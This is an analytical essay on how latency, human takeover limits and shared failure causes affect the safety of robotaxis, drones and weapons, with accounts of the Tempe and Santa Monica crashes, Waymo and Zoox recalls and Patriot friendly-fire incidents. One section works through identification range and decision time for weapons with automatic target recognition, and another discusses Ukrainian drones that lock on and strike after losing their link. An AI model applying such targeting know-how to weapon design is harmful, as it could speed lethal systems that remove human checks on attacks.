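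These scores measure how accurately the boxes are placed, but they don't measure whether the car crashes. *SWIFT* (2026) tested how delay affects driving by delaying a simulated car's commands over 220 routes. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the car had a driving score of 75.6 and completed 52 per cent of the routes successfully. At 500 milliseconds, its driving score fell to 50.2. At one second, the score was 11.3 and the car successfully completed less than 1 per cent of the routes.

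In the experiment, a car with a one-second delay also made only one decision a second, so the results combine the effects of delay and infrequent decisions. *Beyond Planning* suggests that infrequent decisions cause much of the decline in driving. When its simulated car received new perception results only five times a second and held each command until the next result, it drove far worse. When a fast controller kept updating the commands between results, the driving score hardly changed. A car can therefore tolerate slow perception if it keeps correcting its steering and speed, but no controller or forecast can account for a person the sensors have not yet detected.

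### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica and drove on with no one on board. It turned into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the Waymo and crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately.

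The weather was clear and the road dry. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its account does not give the speed at impact or the time when the car's sensors could first have detected the girl. Without that time, nobody outside the investigation can calculate how quickly the car responded.

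Waymo says in *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that it slowed to less than 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo also claims that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This figure comes from a computer model, not from the federal investigation. It probably relies on the reference driver described in Waymo (2022), who is unimpaired and always watching the danger.

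If Waymo's speeds are right, a small difference in response time explains the whole gap. Assuming the car and the imaginary driver both brake at 7 m/s², the driver starts braking only 0.3 seconds later. The car needed about half a metre more to stop in time. If it had started braking 0.07 seconds earlier, it would have stopped without touching her.

A lower approach speed would also have prevented the collision. Over the same braking distance, a car can stop in time if the square of its initial speed is no more than 17² − 6² = 253, which gives a maximum of 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the car would have stopped in time even without responding faster, assuming it was at the same point when the girl appeared and braked just as hard.

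Waymo's comparison assumes that the human driver is also travelling at 17 mph, so it tests only how each responds after the girl appears. Safety experts quoted in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) said that context, judgement and driving experience also help prevent crashes. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of waiting vehicles might have slowed down beforehand. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the US road safety regulator NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. Even if Waymo is right about how the human driver would have reacted, its car may have been going too fast.

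*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentioned this investigation but gave no result as of 9 November.

### How fast a drone can safely fly

A drone can swerve as well as brake, but it also needs enough warning. Falanga and colleagues (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, worked out how latency limits the speed of a drone that must dodge a fixed obstacle without slowing down. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, give the formula as

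v_max = R / (t + 2√(r/a))

R is the detection range, t is the latency, r is the distance the drone must move sideways, and a is its sideways acceleration. The drone accelerates over the first half of r and slows down over the second, and each half takes √(r/a) seconds. It must finish this move before it has flown forward by R.

A drone that can accelerate at 10 m/s² takes 0.57 seconds to sidestep 0.8 metres. If it detects obstacles 2 metres away, an ordinary camera with a latency of 26 milliseconds limits its speed to 3.38 metres a second. An event camera, whose pixels each report changes in brightness as they happen instead of waiting for a full image, has a latency of 7 milliseconds and raises the limit to 3.49. The gain is only 3 per cent because the drone needs most of the available time to move aside. For a more agile drone that can accelerate at 200 m/s², the same change of camera raises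 the limit by 14 per cent, from 13.1 to 15 metres a second. Doubling the detection range would double the maximum speed in either case.

The 2019 study also tested the event camera on a real quadrotor, which detected and avoided objects that people threw at it. The top speed in these tests was 3.5 metres a second, and detection ran on board 100 times a second (Scaramuzza and Gallego, 2019). *Dynamic obstacle avoidance for quadrotors with event cameras* (Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza, 2020) continued this work because drones then took tens of milliseconds to react, which was too long for fast flight among moving objects. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) added a delay that the original formula leaves out, the time a quadrotor takes to tilt before it can accelerate sideways.

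Sensing and computing are now so fast that they are seldom the main limit. Bonazzi, Vogt and colleagues (2025) reported an end-to-end latency of about 2.1 milliseconds in *Towards Low-Latency Event-based Obstacle Avoidance on a FPGA-Drone*. Collecting enough events to analyse took almost half of that time. Reducing the latency to zero would make little further difference in the 0.57-second manoeuvre above.

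Mandaokar and Rinner used radar, which works through smoke and measures an object's speed directly. Their drone processed each radar frame in 14 milliseconds but took 75 milliseconds from first detecting a ball to commanding an evasive move, because the software usually waited for more frames before deciding. The move itself took 0.33 seconds. To avoid a ball approaching at 14.6 metres a second, the fastest they measured, the drone has to start responding when the ball is still about 6.7 metres away.

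The drone avoided the ball in all 59 test flights, but a fast response does not help if the radar fails to detect the ball. In tests with a stationary drone, the software had only to detect a ball and order an evasive move. With the smallest balls, it did so in 94 per cent of throws in light but only 70 per cent in smoke.

### The decision window for a weapon

A weapon with automatic target recognition has to get close enough to identify a target, but must decide while it can still turn away. The range at which it can identify something is

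R = f × s / n

where s is the size of the target, n the number of pixels it must cover in the image, and f the focal length of the camera measured in pixels. A larger f makes the target look bigger but usually narrows the field of view, so the weapon may not find the target in the first place.

With a camera whose focal length is 8,000 pixels, a vehicle 2 metres high appears 16 pixels high at 1,000 metres. Johnson's rule of eight line pairs for identification requires at least 16 pixels, so the weapon can identify the vehicle at that distance. If it must commit to the attack by 500 metres because it can no longer steer clear after that, it has 10 seconds to decide at a closing speed of 50 metres a second. At 250 metres a second it has 2 seconds, which a half-second processing delay reduces to 1.5.

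The number of pixels the recogniser needs matters just as much. If it needs 32 pixels to tell this vehicle from a similar civilian one, it can identify the vehicle only at 500 metres, the distance at which it must commit. That leaves no time to decide at either speed, however fast the computer is. Haze, or a target half hidden by trees, can have the same effect. Johnson derived his rule from human viewers, so developers have to measure how many pixels their software needs.

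*Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) calculated the reaction time for a system that helps aircraft avoid each other. The system needed 14 pixels to track another aircraft with 95 per cent reliability, which limited its range to 287 metres for a six-rotor drone and 525 metres for a larger aircraft. In a head-on approach, it had 14.4 seconds to react to the drone but only 13.1 seconds to react to the larger aircraft, because the two aircraft were closing twice as fast. These times are for detecting and avoiding an aircraft. A weapon that must also identify its target has to get closer first, so a person checking its choice has only the time left after that.

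## Whether a human can intervene in time

To correct a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out before the harm is done. A driver at the wheel may have a second or two to do this, while an agent helping a stopped car may have minutes. The operator of a jammed drone cannot intervene at all, because commands don't reach the drone.

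### How long drivers take to take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 experiments. In a typical one, a volunteer in a simulated self-driving car might read or play a game until an alarm sounds because crashed cars are blocking the lane. Takeover time runs from the alarm, or from the event if there is no alarm, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

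The experiments had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average times, one for each group and set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. A car at 108 km/h travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds.

Drivers' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mainly shows that drivers take longer when they have more time. The mean was 2.25 seconds in conditions that Zhang and colleagues rated as highly urgent and 3.95 seconds in conditions with little urgency.

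To isolate the effect of distraction and other factors, they also compared conditions within the same experiment:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver holds a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| The driver's eyes are closed (few experiments) | 1.19 s slower |
| The driver looks at a task that needs no handheld device | 0.29 s slower |
| The car requests a takeover, instead of giving no warning | 0.58 s faster |
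| The request includes a sound, not only a light (few experiments) | 1.41 s faster |
| The driver takes over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |

The last row suggests that real drivers would respond more slowly than the overall mean. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so many had just practised, unlike someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for three months. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. On the other hand, people in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower than they would be on the road.

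In some of the experiments, drivers who had little time to take over responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

### The drivers in the tail

Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average driver. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that most drivers are fairly quick but some take far longer than the mean. They conclude that no fixed time allowed for a takeover can suit everyone.

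In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 3.52 seconds to take over in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If the times followed a lognormal distribution, about 1 driver in 90 would need more than 7 seconds and 1 in 2,800 more than 10. If 100,000 cars each requested one takeover a week and allowed 10 seconds for it, about 35 drivers a week would respond too late. This estimate extrapolates well beyond what the experiment measured and assumes that every driver is awake.

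Liang and colleagues calculated a shorter mean time, 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers. But the drivers were probably trained testers who expected trouble, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly a customer watching a film would take over.

A carmaker can give the driver more time to take over, but the car then has to recognise the problem from farther away. At 108 km/h, giving the driver 10 seconds means requesting the takeover 300 metres ahead. The car can do this when it is approaching the end of a mapped stretch of motorway, but it cannot when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead or the perception system has missed an obstacle.

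If a takeover request comes very early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose a time budget that adapts to the driver: a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. To predict that time, the car would need to detect whether the driver is alert, holding a phone or asleep. That requires another sensing system, which can also make errors.

### Bainbridge and the rare, hard cases

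Participants in these experiments know that something will happen within the hour, whereas a supervising driver may wait months for an error. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well people watch for rare events, after Britain's air force found that its radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small, regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about one in six double steps during the first half-hour and more than one in four during the next.

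In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with those they could not work out how to automate. The operator therefore gets the rare, hard cases. People who only watch a process also lose the skills and the knowledge of its current state that they would keep by controlling it by hand, yet they have to take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge also pointed out that designers install a computer because it does the job better than a person, yet expect a person to check whether it is doing the job properly.

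She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but a Level 2 car fits the description. If the car makes a mistake every ten minutes, the driver stays alert and gets plenty of practice. If it makes one every 1,000 hours, someone who drives for an hour a day will face one about every three years.

Better automation can therefore fail to make the car and driver together safer. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance and its driver catches 90, so 10 get through. An improved version makes only 20 over the same distance, but its bored driver catches only half, so 10 still get through. These numbers are invented, and in practice the gain from fewer errors may well outweigh the loss of attention. But drivers may not catch the same share of errors in a new car as they did in the old one, so their old catch rate shouldn't be used to estimate the new car's safety.

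Airlines deal with the same problem by having pilots regularly practise rare failures in simulators. Pilots at cruising height also usually have more than a few seconds to respond. Car buyers typically don't get this training or have that much time.

### Tempe, second by second

The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 shows the danger of a design that relies on a person who has stopped watching. The most detailed account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road at night when its radar first detected her, more than 100 metres ahead.

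| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
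| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

The car detected her in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her tracking history, so it could not work out which way she was moving. It kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Uber had not designed the system to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

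Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the human operator took over, but it did not warn the operator. If the car could still avoid a crash after the second had passed, it would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed. If not, it would only slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

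When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the collision speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, in the ideal case where the brakes took effect immediately.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that, with the braking on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the simulation still suggests that switching off the braking removed substantial protection.

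That left the operator, who was supposed to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake. But she spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and didn't look up until about 1 second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

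About 19 minutes earlier, the system had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and she had taken control within 3 seconds. She could evidently respond to an alarm about as quickly as drivers in experiments, but in the emergency the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described the Uber operator's long distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop checking a system that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely reviewed the video of the remaining one.

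Uber fixed several of these faults after the crash. It changed the software to keep the tracking history and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. But the human role became workable only with more people and equipment to monitor the operator.

### Too much trust in the Patriot

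Supervisors can also fail while paying full attention. Crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, had the same task as someone checking an automatic target recogniser. The Patriot relies on radar rather than cameras, so its errors are not evidence about computer vision.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. Its crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist.

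In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Operators had a reason to trust it, since a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die. But the board also counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and only nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the system had mistaken just one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

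A crew that sees only the label "missile" cannot tell which kind of alarm it has. To do better than the software, the crew needs enough time to get information the software lacks, for example by calling air traffic controllers.

### What a quarter of a second costs at a distance

A remote driver has an extra disadvantage because both the picture from the vehicle and the driver's commands arrive late. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies how long their signals take to travel one way.

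| Company | Average one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

If the latency is 250 milliseconds each way, a car travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) moves 3.75 metres before the image reaches the remote agent and another 3.75 metres while the command travels back. If the agent takes one second to react, the car covers 22.5 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 6 m/s² takes about another 19 metres, for a total of about 41. A car that detects the hazard itself and responds in half a second stops in about 26 metres.

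Markey's office cites research suggesting that remote driving can become dangerous at a latency of 300 milliseconds. It also acknowledges that nobody has established such a limit for remote assistance, which is all that most of these companies say they use. At 10 mph, the limit Tesla sets for its remote drivers, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

Averages also obscure periods of network congestion. May Mobility's worst case is about four times its average. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to make a safe stop, typically at the side of the road, if they cannot reach an agent in time.

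### Seventy agents and a power cut

Remote staff can also be slow to respond when too many cars need them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo has roughly 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars. The companies refuse to disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders can't work out how busy these agents are.

Staffing limits how many requests the agents can answer. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer at most 8,400 an hour, or one from each car every 21 minutes. The usual number of requests must be well below that, or they would pile up. But the agents can keep up only if the cars run into trouble at different times.

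On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the cars sometimes asked a human agent to confirm this. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

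Suppose 500 cars stop at dark junctions in the same minute. Seventy agents who take 30 seconds per request can clear 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits more than three and a half minutes. If only half the agents are trained for the task, it waits about seven minutes. Although every car has stopped safely, one may block a fire engine while it waits.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution and would adapt them to the size of its fleet. Staffing such a check costs little with 50 cars, but with thousands the company must either hire enough people to handle the requests on the busiest day of the year or let the cars decide more for themselves.

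### A wrong answer with time to spare

In Austin on 12 January 2026, an agent wrongly told a stopped Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. Haste did not cause the error. According to the NTSB, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, in daylight and clear weather. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the adjacent lane before the Waymo sent its question, and a fourth passed before the agent answered.

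Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. It may have, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The car had been standing still, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so video delayed by a quarter of a second would have shown much the same scene. The agent may have misread the video, or assumed from the passing traffic that the bus was not loading. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The office also objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local driving licence, but this agent worked in Michigan.

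The incident shows that extra time alone does not make a human check reliable. Reliability also depends on how the car uses the human's answer. Suppose the car wrongly decides that a stopped school bus is safe to pass in 1 case out of 100, and an agent makes the same mistake just as often. If the agent's answer always overrides the car's, 1 bus in 100 is still at risk. If the car may pass only when both judge it safe, and their mistakes are unrelated, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000. However, either of them can then delay the car unnecessarily, and the company needs a way to settle disagreements.

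### When a drone loses its operator

In a war zone, the enemy tries to cut the link between a drone and its operator. A jammer broadcasts noise on the drone's frequency so that the receiver cannot pick out the operator's signal. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, which favours the defender. If the operator is 10 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres away, the jamming is 400 times stronger than the operator's signal when it reaches the drone. As the drone descends, hills and trees may also block the operator's signal.

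The link between a drone and its operator tends to fail when the operator most needs it. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, as El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reported in August. Besides jamming, steep dives can interrupt the link to the Hornet, an attack drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, because its antenna can lose the satellites.

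Ukraine's answer is target lock, in which the operator picks a target and the drone then follows it on its own. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone near Kyiv. The pilot locked onto a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. Its onboard computer can handle the last 500 metres of a flight. At 30 metres a second, that stretch takes up to 17 seconds, during which the operator could not call off the attack if the link failed.

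How well this works in combat is much harder to establish. Yaroslav Azhnyuk told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but his company makes and sells the drone. A demonstration with one car on a dirt road doesn't show how often the drone hits the right vehicle in smoke or among similar ones. The armed forces that use these drones also have reasons to exaggerate, so any hit rates they publish need independent checking.

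How much the human still decides is also uncertain. Zhluktenko says all the systems now in use keep a human very much in the loop, according to UNIAN's *Украинские БПЛА научились поражать цель, даже когда РФ глушит связь с оператором*. But UNIAN also repeats Ukraine's account of Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases. In that account, some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. If this is accurate, people chose the bases and the type of target, but software may have made the final match. UNIAN and El HuffPost drew on the same Business Insider interview with Zhluktenko, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

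Experts quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describe a further step, in which an operator guides a drone to an area and the drone then searches for a target itself by comparing its camera images with stored images of tanks and other equipment. One of them warns that an error during a long autonomous flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians, and expects operators to remain necessary for years. Irina Terekh, the head of the weapons maker Fire Point, also says that a human should make the final decision, but she says that the company's guidance system can recognise a target and make the final approach after a long loss of communication. The human may therefore have made that decision many minutes before the final approach.

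Azhnyuk argues that Ukraine cannot risk insisting on human decisions if Russia does not, since machines decide in microseconds and people may take minutes or longer. This is a serious argument about what an army at war may have to accept, but it also implies that a person will often be unable to intervene in time.

### Where slow help is enough

Robotaxi companies can fairly reply that much of this evidence doesn't apply to their remote agents, whose job is to get stuck cars moving, not to save pedestrians. Those cars are already stopped, so they travel no distance during a delay of 250 milliseconds or even 20 seconds.

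This reply is convincing when a car has stopped in a sensible place and can identify what help it needs. Help is then useful even if it is slow, so the takeover studies are not evidence against it. The reply is less convincing where stopping creates a new danger, as on a fast road, or where hundreds of cars stop together. Such help, like a takeover request, also depends on the car detecting that it has a problem.

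Some errors come with a warning sign that designers can use. In Tempe, the classification of the object ahead kept changing for more than three seconds. If the car had responded by braking gently at 2 m/s² from 4.2 seconds before the impact, it would have reached the same point about 1.3 seconds later, at 20 mph instead of 39. At a normal walking pace, Herzberg would have been nearly 2 metres further on, perhaps just clear of the car. The operator would also have had longer to look up, and might have felt the car slow down.

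A drone can also gain time by circling or flying home when its link fails. For a delivery or survey drone, that is usually the right response. For an attack drone, it is a military disadvantage, because if an army programs its drones to break off whenever the link fails, the enemy can stop an attack by switching on a jammer.

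## Whether errors strike all safeguards at once

When nobody can step in, a driverless car or a drone depends on its other safeguards, such as a second kind of sensor, a runtime monitor or a safe stop. These protect people only if at least one still works when the others fail. A single condition, such as fog, a gap in the training data or an enemy's decoy, can defeat several at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

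### One shared failure in a hundred

Take two sensing channels that each fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the failures have a cause that disables both channels. The joint rate becomes

joint rate = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

where p is the failure rate of one channel and β (beta) is the share of failures that the channels have in common. The first term is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. The second is about 10⁻⁸, small enough to ignore. Both channels therefore fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

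| Share of failures in common | Hours until two channels fail together | Hours until three channels fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| 0.1% | 9 million | 10 million |
| 1% | 990,000 | 1 million |
| 10% | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The last column assumes that a shared cause disables all three channels, so the third adds almost no protection. Shared failures also limit the benefit of improving each channel. If designers make each of two channels ten times more reliable but 1 per cent of failures are still shared, the joint failure rate falls tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

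Mobileye's three-channel design needs far more independence than this. If each channel failed once in 100,000 hours, its formula allowed two channels to fail together at most 1.7 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Under the beta formula, this means that no more than about one failure in 140,000 can have a shared cause.

Testing the channels one at a time cannot reveal the failures they share, and testing them together may miss these failures if they are rare. In 100,000 hours of recordings, a channel that fails once in 10,000 hours fails about ten times. If 1 per cent of those failures are shared, there is a 90 per cent chance that the recordings contain no shared failure.

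The model is crude because it treats a shared cause as disabling both channels completely. Fog, for example, may blind a camera, weaken a lidar and hardly affect a radar. The value of β is also usually an engineer's estimate, so the result is only as accurate as that estimate.

### Why errors cluster

Errors in successive frames often have a shared cause too. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames in ordinary light, but in 50 per cent when a low sun shines into the camera, which happens for 1 per cent of driving time. The detector would miss all five frames in about one of every 3,200 five-frame sequences, nearly always in low sun. If misses were independent and occurred at the detector's average rate of about 1.5 per cent, this would happen only once in 1.4 billion sequences.

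Running a second model on the same images has the same weakness, because glare can make both models miss a pedestrian even if they share no code. If both have these miss rates, they miss the same pedestrian in about 1 frame in 385, whereas multiplying their average miss rates gives 1 in 4,500.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have, because different people made mistakes on the same hard problems.

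Training data is another source of errors that neural networks share. If several developers use images with few road workers in yellow clothing, all their models may miss such workers. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool one network often fooled another that had learned from different images. Running several AI models side by side, as in *Connected Dependability Cage*, therefore protects best against faults that only one model has. The conventional software in that design offers a different kind of protection because it does not learn from images.

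The cars in a robotaxi fleet also largely run the same driving software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. One happened on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If 13 unrelated events were scattered at random over those 38 days, the chance of seven falling on the same day would be about one in two million. It is much more likely that many cars with the same software met similar road closures and failed for the same reason.

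### Floods, smoke, cones and a hidden officer

In 2026, Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued recalls over four conditions that their cars handled badly. The companies changed the cars' software and restricted their driving, without workshop visits. Whether another sensor would have helped depends on whether the car failed to detect something, keep track of it or choose the right response.

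**Flooded roads.** On 20 April, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed but drove on. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the flood swept it into a creek in San Antonio. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

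Here the car detected the danger but made the wrong decision. It should have stopped, because it had no measurement of the water's depth. A second sensor confirming the water would not by itself have stopped the car. A sensor that measured the depth might have helped, but cameras and lidar mainly detect the surface.

**Heavy smoke.** On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into smoke that hid a fire scene where firefighters had not yet put out cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped inside the scene, and a remote worker guided it back out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox wrote that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, so this was mainly a perception failure.

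Smoke, for example, can cause errors in cameras and lidar at the same time, because it scatters both visible light and the lidar's laser light. Radar waves pass through smoke, so radar can still detect objects behind it, but it does not detect the smoke itself and gives no warning of a fire.

Zoox found no other such event and updated all 105 vehicles in the recall. But Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* quotes a letter in which NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". He called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency".

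In Phoenix in April, Waymo's cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs they had not recognised, which was a failure of perception. In the San Francisco Bay Area in May, its cars drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane. Waymo gave two possible causes for the May events: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The failure could therefore have been in perception, decision-making or both.

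The repair depends on this distinction. A car that does not recognise the cones needs better perception, but even perfect perception will not keep a car out of the coned-off area if it treats a slow vehicle in the next lane as the greater danger. Waymo's June update changed both the perception software and the software that weighs such dangers.

On 8 May, a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which covers the recall in full, explains that the software did not reliably retain the officer's command once the officer was out of view.

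The car had detected the signal and obeyed it, but failed to retain it. More sensors would hardly have helped, since the same passing vehicles block both cameras and lidar. The car needed a rule that a command to stop remains in force until someone cancels it. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

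A crash report that NHTSA (2026) received from Waymo probably describes the same collision, although the public copy omits the day. In Austin in May, a Waymo drove into a junction where police were directing traffic. It slowed to give way to a car that an officer had directed into the junction, but that car hit the Waymo's front right side. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles needed towing. Waymo wrote that its car stopped and "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection", but did not mention an order to stop. If this is the same crash, a reader of Waymo's first report could easily have taken it for an ordinary collision at a junction.

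Memory also failed in the Tempe crash, where Uber's test car discarded the pedestrian's tracking history each time it changed her classification. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then moved off too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), though the cause may not have been a memory failure.

### California's freeway ban

Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. Its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November the company restricted where its cars could drive to keep them away from such lanes, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

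In one of the autumn incidents, on 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

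On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). When it later recalled 4,488 vehicles, it had no final remedy.

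California's DMV will consider lifting its freeway ban on Waymo robotaxis once the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cars must therefore respond correctly to a cone as well as detect it.

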